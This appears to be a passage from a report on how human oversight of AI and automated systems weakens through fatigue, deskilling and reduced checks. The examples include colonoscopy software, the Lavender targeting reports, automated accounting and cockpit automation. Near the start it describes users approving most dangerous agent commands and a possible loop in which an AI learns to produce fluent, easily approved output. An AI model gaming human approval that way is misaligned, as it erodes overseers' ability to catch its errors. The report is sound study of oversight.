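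An engineering consultant who worked on underwater vehicles for energy companies said that people should always be in the loop at the start, but that the industry could "incrementally release the human" once confidence in the system had grown. The consultant wanted that confidence to come from testing each of the system's many parts, and had seen engineers skip this step when they extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. On a later trial run, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and set off its automatic shutdown. Success with the earlier version had apparently made new tests seem unnecessary, though the consultant's account does not establish why the engineers left them out.

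Not everyone expected good performance to lead to fewer human checks. One bank's policy required a human in the loop for all its AI systems. A practitioner in enterprise software said, "I don't trust AI at all", and relied on human validation and quality checks. Several others worried that AI was producing work faster than people could review it, which would make human checks harder to maintain even where confidence in AI was low.

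These interviews are evidence of what experienced people intend, not of what their organisations later did. Bosch and colleagues chose participants for their varied experience and found many of them through professional contacts, so the sample can show that some practitioners regard human approval as a temporary stage, but not how common that view is. An organisation that plans to end the check has less reason to invest in the skills and tools that would keep it effective.

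Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that overseeing an AI agent itself causes deskilling, even while the check is still in place, and that this decline may then affect the AI. Developers often train and evaluate systems on people's approvals. A tired user who accepts a fluent summary without reading further can therefore teach a system to produce more such summaries, which are easier to approve without thought, and the quality of oversight falls again.

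Anthropic's experiment suggests how misleading approvals could be as a training signal. A developer who counted each approval as a sign of good behaviour would have recorded 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands as successes. Nothing indicates that Anthropic did this. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a working system.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a person can read a search result before acting on it, whereas an agent carries out a long plan for the user, who tries to keep up. This is a good reason not to expect much from practice alone. But the comparison between plans and single commands suggests that people could also adapt by reviewing fewer steps and keeping their attention for decisions they can understand. That would reduce the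 number of human checks without necessarily weakening oversight.

Another objection is that better-aligned AI will need less human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues respond that developers cannot rely on users' preferences to produce better-aligned AI, because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. This argument is weaker against an automated check such as auto mode, which does not depend on users noticing anything. It still applies to whatever the check misses, because users who no longer see each command know less about what the agent has done.

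### Lavender

A defence architect told Bosch and colleagues that national law kept a human responsible for lethal decisions by autonomous systems, but expected that law to change quickly in an active conflict. A press report describes a human check that became much weaker during Israel's war in Gaza, though it apparently remained formally in place.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's selections and found about 90 per cent correct. The army then gave general approval for officers to use Lavender's lists, about two weeks into the war.

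Intelligence staff had previously used Lavender only as an aid and investigated potential targets individually. After the approval, one source said, an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check could catch a woman listed by mistake, since the armed groups' fighters were men, but not a man who had a similar name to a fighter or had been given a fighter's old phone. The sources said the army then bombed many of the listed people in their homes, often killing their families.

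Even if the sample was accurate, it did not justify such a brief check. At 90 per cent accuracy, about 100 of every 1,000 people on the list are wrongly identified. The sample tested only the system, so it did not show how many of those 100 officers would find in a 20-second review.

The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law. The army's account of the rules and the officers' account of the practice could both be partly true, because an organisation can require an independent examination but give people too little time to do it.

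If the sources are right, Lavender's accuracy check helped cause the reduction in human review, since they said the army based its approval on it. But they also described constant pressure from commanders to produce more targets, which might have led to cursory reviews whatever the check had found. No public document records the check, the decision or the reasons for it. The causal link is plausible, but the evidence for it is the sources' account, which the army disputes.

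## Do clinicians lose skill when AI becomes routine?

Someone with the time and authority to check an AI system can still fail if they no longer recognise its mistakes. Researchers have measured this skill most directly in colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and searches the lining for adenomas, which are polyps that can become cancer, while withdrawing it. Detection software draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether each box marks a real polyp and must also find any that the software misses.

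The standard measure of this work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer afterwards. The relevant rate for deskilling is the one doctors achieve with the software switched off.

### Lower detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from about the three months before the software arrived with those from about the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival to give doctors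 time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

Before they began using the AI software, clinicians found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

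The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a fall, but the true fall could be small or very large. The interval does not account for anything else that changed that winter. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been, equivalent to a fall from 28.4 per cent to about 21.5.

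The average number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Doctors found cancer in six patients before the software was introduced and in eight afterwards. The missing adenomas may therefore have been mostly less dangerous ones, but advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for the study to rule out a change.

The published totals also give a rate for each centre:

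| Centre | Unaided rate before AI | Unaided rate after AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Detection fell at every centre, but much of the overall fall came from centre 3. At the other centres combined, the rate fell from 24.7 to 20.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the doctors, the rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent for the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent for the 14 men. The women account for about two-thirds of the 39 missing detections. Nothing in the study explains why AI would affect women more, and with only five women, the difference may have nothing to do with sex.

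Centres that happened to have an unusually good autumn would tend to look worse in winter whether or not they had AI. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain why the centres with the highest rates fell furthest. It does not explain the overall fall well, because centres that were unlucky in autumn should have improved.

### Did the patients or the workload change?

AI use during the second period was determined by the examination date, but nothing comparable determined which patients came before the software and which came after. The later unaided group included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, and was slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones. For age to explain the whole fall in detection, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had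 to drop by nearly 30 percentage points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59.

A larger concern is that the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. Patients who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the researchers did not know why 37 per cent of the patients examined without AI had come for a colonoscopy.

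Doctors with fuller lists may also have hurried, although their total workload probably rose less than these figures suggest because screening examinations had stopped. The researchers had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which would help to show whether they hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that the paper does not make clear whether the trial had randomly assigned every patient in the later unaided group.

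With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3 per cent), also below the earlier unaided rate of 28.4 per cent. The difference could be due to chance, but these centres showed no visible gain from AI even while using it.

If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both rates would have fallen, and deskilling would account for less of the decline. Doctors might also have inspected the bowel less thoroughly, whether the software was on or off. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it would miss an adenoma behind a fold that the doctor never checked.

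### Lost skill or changed attention?

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors also kept practising, since they did almost half of the colonoscopies in the second period without AI. Bainbridge's plant operators, by contrast, lost their skill because they had stopped doing the work.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time is unlikely to explain their result, because experienced doctors' skills would not change much in so few months. That argument also counts against lost skill as the explanation. They propose that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, which is closer to a change in attention than a loss of skill.

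Other experiments make such a change plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite one in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. But the Polish doctors could see that the software was off, so any such change in them would have to come from habits they had formed while it was on.

Researchers could distinguish lost skill from reduced attention by showing doctors recorded colonoscopies before and after they start using AI, without the AI's boxes and with a reward for finding every polyp. Doctors who still found as many would have kept the skill, even if they no longer used it fully in the clinic. A missed adenoma is equally dangerous to the patient in both cases, but feedback might be enough to restore attention, while lost skill would probably need retraining.

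Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, suggest that doctors may shift their skill to other tasks. When software reliably spots polyps, a doctor can spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when AI fails, for example through scheduled practice without it. The Polish results give little sign of a useful shift. If doctors had been exposing more of the bowel, the detection rate with AI should have risen above the old unaided rate.

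The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad wrote in an editorial on the study that it provided the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. Three of the study's own researchers assessed the evidence more cautiously, and more reliably, in their reply to van de Sande and other correspondents. They described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect was real.

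### Three years at a Japanese centre

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The same doctors worked in both, so the study could measure their unaided performance while they continued to use AI in the other rooms.

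Of 18,962 patients, 5,717 met the study's conditions. The researchers used propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each patient was to be in the AI group, based on their recorded characteristics, and pairs patients with similar scores. This left 2,356 patients in each group. Matching makes the groups alike in the recorded characteristics, but they can still differ in others.

The researchers tracked the doctors with cumulative summation, a running total that shows whether performance is drifting. In its simplest form, x is 1 for a colonoscopy that finds an adenoma and 0 for one that does not, p is a target rate, and the total after n examinations is:

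S = (x₁ − p) + (x₂ − p) + … + (xₙ − p)

With a target of 25 per cent, a doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients adds 5 to the running total, and one who finds them in 20 subtracts 5. A lasting change in performance changes the slope of the line that plots this total. The line can keep rising even when performance falls, because a doctor whose rate drops from 40 to 28 per cent is still above the target. The fall at the third Polish centre would have appeared this way, as a slower rise.

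In the Japanese study, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before the software arrived improved over time, including in rooms without AI. Those who started below 25 per cent showed no significant change when working without AI. These results conflict with the Polish result most directly for doctors with high detection rates, since the Polish centres with the highest initial rates had the largest declines.

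Three years of follow-up makes a lasting decline less likely, but it also gives doctors time to improve for other reasons. The centre had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so perhaps its doctors would have improved faster without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, calls the results reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre and that its team included developers of the software. The editorial also wrongly states that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

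Adenoma counts may also hide a change in what doctors notice. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that the Japanese doctors had found more large adenomas and invasive cancers without AI. They suggested that the AI's boxes might draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team reported that doctors found 72 high-grade adenomas with AI and 79 without, and 16 invasive cancers with AI and 31 without. The gap in high-grade adenomas looks wider in the percentages quoted in the exchange (3.0 per cent with AI and 4.6 per cent without), but these seem to be shares of all the growths found, and AI adds many small growths to that total. There is no real difference between 72 and 79 high-grade adenomas in two groups of 2,356 patients.

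The gap in cancers is harder to dismiss, but the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, and a doctor is unlikely to overlook something that large because of a box elsewhere on the screen. Okumura's team thinks unrecorded differences between the patients are a more likely cause. That is plausible, but it also means that matching did not make the groups fully comparable.

### Newer trials in Norway and the United States

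Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

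| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did not get significantly worse at finding polyps. Their odds of finding one in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points in the detection rate to a rise of about two. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside it, although the two studies counted different things.

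Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. But the Norwegian trial included no unaided examinations during the AI phase, so its researchers could not have seen a dip in skill followed by a recovery.

The experienced Norwegian doctors also detected no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. If so, the trial is weak evidence about doctors who do. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026). Most of those late in their careers chose to stop using the software because its false alarms distracted them. Those early in their careers relied on it more and often responded to every alert. If that pattern is common, the most skilled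 doctors may be the least at risk of losing skill.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, has questioned the many trials in which doctors found more adenomas with AI than without. If using AI makes doctors worse at working unaided, their unaided results in those trials would be artificially poor, and the software would look more helpful than it is. A much larger American study bears on this suggestion.

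Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, avoided that problem. They randomly chose which hospitals in the US veterans' health system received the software, so doctors at the others continued without it. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the 42 sites with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the 97 without, so a decline in doctors' unaided work cannot explain the whole benefit of AI. The gain was smaller than the roughly eight points found in pooled trials. Mori's explanation may account for some of the difference, but so may the fact that doctors in the veterans' system were free to leave the software off.

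The American study did not measure how the doctors with AI would have performed without it, and Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on the doctors' skill remains undetermined. The veterans' system has decided to buy the software for all its sites, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The effect may soon be harder to study there because the system will have few doctors left who have never used the software.

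### Radiology and other specialties

Outside colonoscopy, researchers have mostly measured how clinicians perform while AI is running. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the evidence on AI and diagnosis and closely appraised nine studies. Only one, the Polish colonoscopy study, measured whether doctors kept their skill. Sánchez classes deskilling as an early signal that still needs testing.

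Good results with AI do not show whether clinicians keep their skill without it. In a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. The AI also cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. Patients appear to have benefited, but radiologists who read fewer images get less practice, and the trial did not test its radiologists without AI afterwards.

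Sánchez also describes experiments in which mammogram readers became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and in which doctors trained to use AI critically still followed its bad advice. These experiments measured performance, but they show automation bias rather than lost skill.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses in a US survey feared losing skills by relying too heavily on AI. In the veterans' study, a quarter of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey were worried about overreliance.

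Such answers are a poor substitute for testing. In the same veterans' survey, 40 per cent of doctors thought the software had not changed their detection rate (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). Some may have been right, but the average rate at their hospitals had risen by four points. If doctors don't notice an improvement of that size, they may not notice a decline either.

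### Trainees who never acquire the skill

Trainees who learn with AI from the start may never develop skills that their older colleagues could lose. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, call this never-skilling and consider it a greater long-term threat than deskilling. An expert who has grown careless still has a skill to recover, and a hospital can compare the expert's work with an earlier record, which a trainee doesn't have.

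Most studies of trainees measure how much AI helps them, not what they have learned. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports, from one hospital's records, that trainees found adenomas in 51.5 per cent of patients when they used AI and 27.2 per cent when they did not. In a randomised trial by Yamaguchi, Shimoda and colleagues (2023), *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, both an expert and one of six trainees examined each patient. Trainees with AI missed 25.6 per cent of adenomas and those without it missed 38.6 per cent, although both groups found at least one adenoma in about the same share of patients. This help benefits patients, but a wide gap between aided and unaided work also means that trainees do much worse when the software is off. An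 editorial on the veterans' study, which Calafiore describes, warned that AI could become a crutch that hides gaps in trainees' skill until it is removed.

In the Norwegian trial, doctors did stop using AI in the final phase. The less experienced doctors had found many more polyps with AI, and the researchers expected the improvement to last. Without it, their detection rate was still 36.3 per cent, above the original 31.9, but three doctors with lower rates had performed few of the later examinations, and the patients were older. After adjustment, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The doctors had apparently not learned to find the extra polyps without AI, but they had not become noticeably worse.

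There is some evidence that training with AI can improve clinicians' skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the independent work of six Polish endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained conventionally. This is the right comparison for detecting never-skilling, but the result suggests the opposite. With only six people, though, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

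Oettl and colleagues describe a study in which trainees who used AI to score lung disease on chest X-rays made significantly fewer errors, agreed with each other more and stayed alert to the AI's mistakes. They argue that reviewing each suggestion reinforces a doctor's reasoning, and that deskilling becomes a serious concern only once AI performs a task entirely by itself. If the Polish result is real, it contradicts this argument, because those doctors remained in charge of every examination. The X-ray study also tested trainees while they had AI, so it is better evidence that they stayed alert than that they learned.

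The more reassuring colonoscopy studies mostly left out beginners. The Norwegian doctors had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and the Japanese study excluded examinations by novices. Neither study could show what happens to doctors who have only ever performed colonoscopies with AI.

Some doctors doubt that losing skill will matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, says he once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, that skill matters less because surgeons can use the newer methods to treat many of those complications too.

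Doctors who use detection software still have to steer the camera, judge the boxes it draws around possible polyps and find the polyps it overlooks. Even if the software improves enough to do most of the searching, hospitals will need some people who can search well without it. Otherwise they would struggle to tell whether a new version misses polyps that the old one found.

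## Why do organisations notice skill loss late?

Organisations mostly judge staff by the quality of their work. When staff use a reliable system, that work can stay excellent while their own skill declines, and managers may not notice until the system fails or somebody switches it off.

### The feedback loop

When an AI system performs well, staff leave more of the work to it, practise less and lose some of their skill, so they detect fewer of its remaining errors. Unless somebody else finds the errors they miss, the organisation records fewer errors than before. The system seems to be improving and staff seem to find little when they check it, which weakens the case for training them or replacing those who leave. The staff who remain then get even less practice.

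Suppose a system makes 100 errors every year, and over several years the probability that checkers catch each one falls from 80 to 40 per cent. Recorded errors fall from 80 to 40, just as they would if the system made half as many errors and checkers still caught 80 per cent of them. If skilled checkers cost €400,000 a year, the cost of each error caught doubles from €5,000 to €10,000. The number of missed errors, which nobody counts, triples from 20 to 60.

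The loop can break at any step. Staff may keep practising because the system does only part of the work, as the Japanese colonoscopy doctors did in rooms without AI. Some skills survive long periods without practice. Less skilled people can still catch obvious errors, and Gaube and colleagues note that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the overseer's ability. Customers or regulators may report errors that staff missed, which corrects the record. An outside rule may also require an organisation to keep skilled people however good the record looks, as two-pilot rules do for airlines.

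### Seven years of automated accounting

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues describe AccComp, their name for a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. Some of its accountants kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. Companies spread the cost of these assets over several years, which is called depreciation. In AccComp's country, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the figure on its tax return, and the differences can build up for years until they are large and hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

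In 2008 the firm adopted a program that did most of this work. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures and produced reports that looked like the official tax form. Its supplier updated it when the law changed. The program also suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask.

The accountants gradually stopped following what the program did, keeping up with the rules, and checking the reports. One often stopped listening during training because the program already took care of the rules. Another copied the program's suggested answers straight into replies to the tax office. They rarely used the function that explained its calculations. Tax officials had regularly queried the firm's reports before 2008, but these queries almost stopped once the program had removed the errors, so the accountants had to explain their figures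 less often.

Managers had made one accountant responsible for learning new rules and teaching them to colleagues. They encouraged the others to take outside training but did not require it, and they never tested what the others knew. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe two connected loops, in which accountants who trusted the program paid less attention and lost skill, and managers who saw good results had little reason to enforce training.

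In 2015 managers decided to replace the program with a general accounting system that had no special functions for fixed assets. They wanted fewer separate systems and did not realise how heavily the accountants depended on the old one. The accountant responsible for the rules was unhappy with the decision and left soon afterwards.

Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had entered the depreciation differences. The old program had done this automatically, and one accountant said staff hadn't known it was necessary. AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's supplier to trace the differences and correct the reports.

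Outside complaints revealed the problem, but only after the firm had removed the software. The program had worked correctly for seven years, so the accountants had no program errors to miss, and managers could not tell from AccComp's clean record what the accountants still knew. The case therefore supports the first and last steps of the feedback loop, in which staff practise less and managers see less reason to maintain skill. It does not test the middle steps, in which staff overlook a system's errors and the record improves as a result.

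The researchers discovered the skill loss by chance in late 2016, while studying automation more generally. They had no tests of skill from before or during the program's use and had to reconstruct the earlier years from interviews. Only four interviewees had experienced the loss themselves. Two of the accountants had joined the department around when the program arrived and never learned the harder cases, so part of the apparent loss was skill they had never developed.

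A single case cannot show how often this happens either. The researchers would have had nothing to investigate at a firm that replaced its software without trouble, and firms that did have trouble may prefer to hide it. Other professional accountants found the researchers' explanation relevant to their own work, which suggests that the problem is familiar but doesn't show how common it is. The findings probably apply best where a system rarely fails, people remain responsible for its results, and nobody tests whether those people can do the work without it.

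### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots return to training regularly, so they have more chances than AccComp's accountants to reveal a loss of skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Over about five hours in a simulator, the pilots flew with different amounts of automation, and the researchers graded their performance.

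The pilots' hand-eye skills held up fairly well. All of them had once trained thoroughly in reading the instruments and steering without aids, but only two still practised this even occasionally. During arrival, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8 per cent of cases with the autopilot on, 23 per cent when steering by hand with a display showing which way to go, and 15 per cent when steering by hand without it. These differences could be due to chance.

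The pilots had much more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the route. The researchers also gave them faulty instruments and switched off the warnings that would have identified the fault.

| Situation | What went wrong | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating without the flight computer | Failed to reach a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Navigating without the flight computer | Missed the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
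| Navigating without the flight computer | Did not fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Faulty altimeter | Strayed from the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 |
| Faulty heading indicator | Strayed from the assigned heading | 6 of 16 |
| False airspeed readings | Slowed or climbed until the stall warning sounded | 15 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation test without a significant error. When instruments were faulty, pilots said aloud that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but often did not go on to find out what. Five did not compare the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. A person overseeing an AI system could fail in the same way, noticing that an answer is odd but not knowing how to investigate it.

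About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their mental skills by actively following what the automation is doing, which could break the feedback loop without turning the system off. But distraction that day might have caused the errors, whatever the pilots' habits on ordinary flights.

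The study tested each pilot only once, so it can't show that anyone's skills had declined. But its results match those of a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, while their memory for procedures and other mental skills deteriorated significantly.

Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in training did no better with the faulty instruments than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. If so, an airline could have complete training records and still not know how its pilots would handle an unfamiliar failure.

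Later research is less reassuring about hand-eye skills. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school, and the researchers concluded that automation erodes fine control. An airline that judges its pilots by their total hours could therefore miss a decline. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that a working group sponsored by the International Civil Aviation Organization has since found many pilots too reliant on automation and weak at flying by hand.

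Pilots may not notice their own skills declining. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled. When they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

Monitoring can discourage the practice that preserves skill. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand on ordinary flights because they fear triggering alerts in the airline's flight-data monitoring. A pilot who practises may have a worse record than one who leaves the autopilot on. Airlines can also use data to find weak skills if they look for them. At one large airline, an analysis found that 30 per cent of pilots moved the rudder excessively and repeatedly after disconnecting the autopilot during an approach.

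### Taking AI away from learners

Recent experiments show how AI can improve people's output while they learn less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library new to them that helps a program run several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution, and all then took a quiz without AI.

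In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), everyone with AI finished both tasks within the 35-minute limit, while four of the 26 people without it did not. A manager who saw only the finished work would have preferred the AI group, but that group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz, against 67 per cent for the others. The gap was widest on debugging, which means finding and explaining faults in code. People need this skill to check what an AI has written.

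Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for programmers with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught the first group to debug. If they are right, an assistant that prevents errors also removes some of the practice people need to recognise the assistant's errors.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Groups that asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent, while groups that relied on it to write or debug their code averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. Each group had only two to seven members. People also chose their own approach, so the more able programmers may simply have asked better questions. After the quiz, some people in the AI group said they wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked.

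The experiment lasted about an hour, so it cannot show how much people would learn over months in a job. The assistant was also a chatbot that responded only when asked. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do more of the work to have a larger effect, which is plausible, but they did not test any.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group worked through problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems unaided. People could skip any problem without penalty.

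| Experiment | Solved: after AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was poor at fractions could pass that test by using the AI. In the second experiment, they screened everyone at the start with problems to solve without the AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The gap in skipped problems in the second experiment could be due to chance.

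In both fractions experiments, about half of the gap in solved problems arose because AI users skipped more of them. Part of the effect may be lower motivation, as Budzyń and colleagues suggested for the Polish colonoscopy doctors. Participants received the same pay whether or not their answers were right, so people at work might try harder. Participants who never had the AI had also just practised on many more problems by themselves. The results are better evidence that AI users missed useful practice than that they lost an ability they already had.

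In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had never had AI. Here too, participants chose how to use the AI. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might fade within hours or build up with daily use.

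### Recovering a skill, or letting it go

AccComp's accountants regained their skills slowly. They studied old client files and worked backwards from the program's spreadsheets to see how it had calculated its figures. The firm held workshops and made outside training compulsory, and staff wrote manuals to preserve what they relearned. By mid-2017, roughly two years after managers decided to replace the program, their skills were clearly improving, but the researchers did not measure whether the accountants had fully recovered them.

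The accountants had advantages that other workers might lack. They could still open the old program's files, and its supplier could send experts. They could also correct a wrong balance sheet later, whereas a pilot with a false airspeed reading needs the right skill within seconds. Accountants who had once known the work may also have relearned it faster than newcomers could learn it, but the study does not compare the two groups.

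Some skills are not worth recovering. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that organisations must let obsolete skills go to benefit from technology, and that maintaining them takes time from learning more useful ones. Few people need to change gears by hand in a car that does it automatically. According to UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024), AccComp's accounting manager still considers automated software highly beneficial and blames complacency for catching the team off guard. That may be fair, since seven years of accurate reports and saved time could outweigh a painful period of relearning. The clearer mistake was removing the software without first checking whether anyone could do its work.

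A skill is harder to give up safely when people remain responsible for the result, as AccComp's accountants were by law. They may not need to do every calculation by hand, but they need to recognise when a figure is missing. Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction for programmers, who will have less need to remember exact commands but must still understand code well enough to find its faults. Pilots may eventually not need to navigate by radio beacon, but they will need to recognise a false airspeed reading for as long as airlines expect them to take over when instruments fail.

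## When does a passed trial justify less supervision?

Keeping people skilled enough to check an AI system costs money, and an organisation whose system has just passed a trial may reasonably ask whether it still needs them. The answer depends on what the trial tested. Good results from a supervised trial show only that the system works well with the usual human check or backup in place.

### What a supervised trial leaves untested

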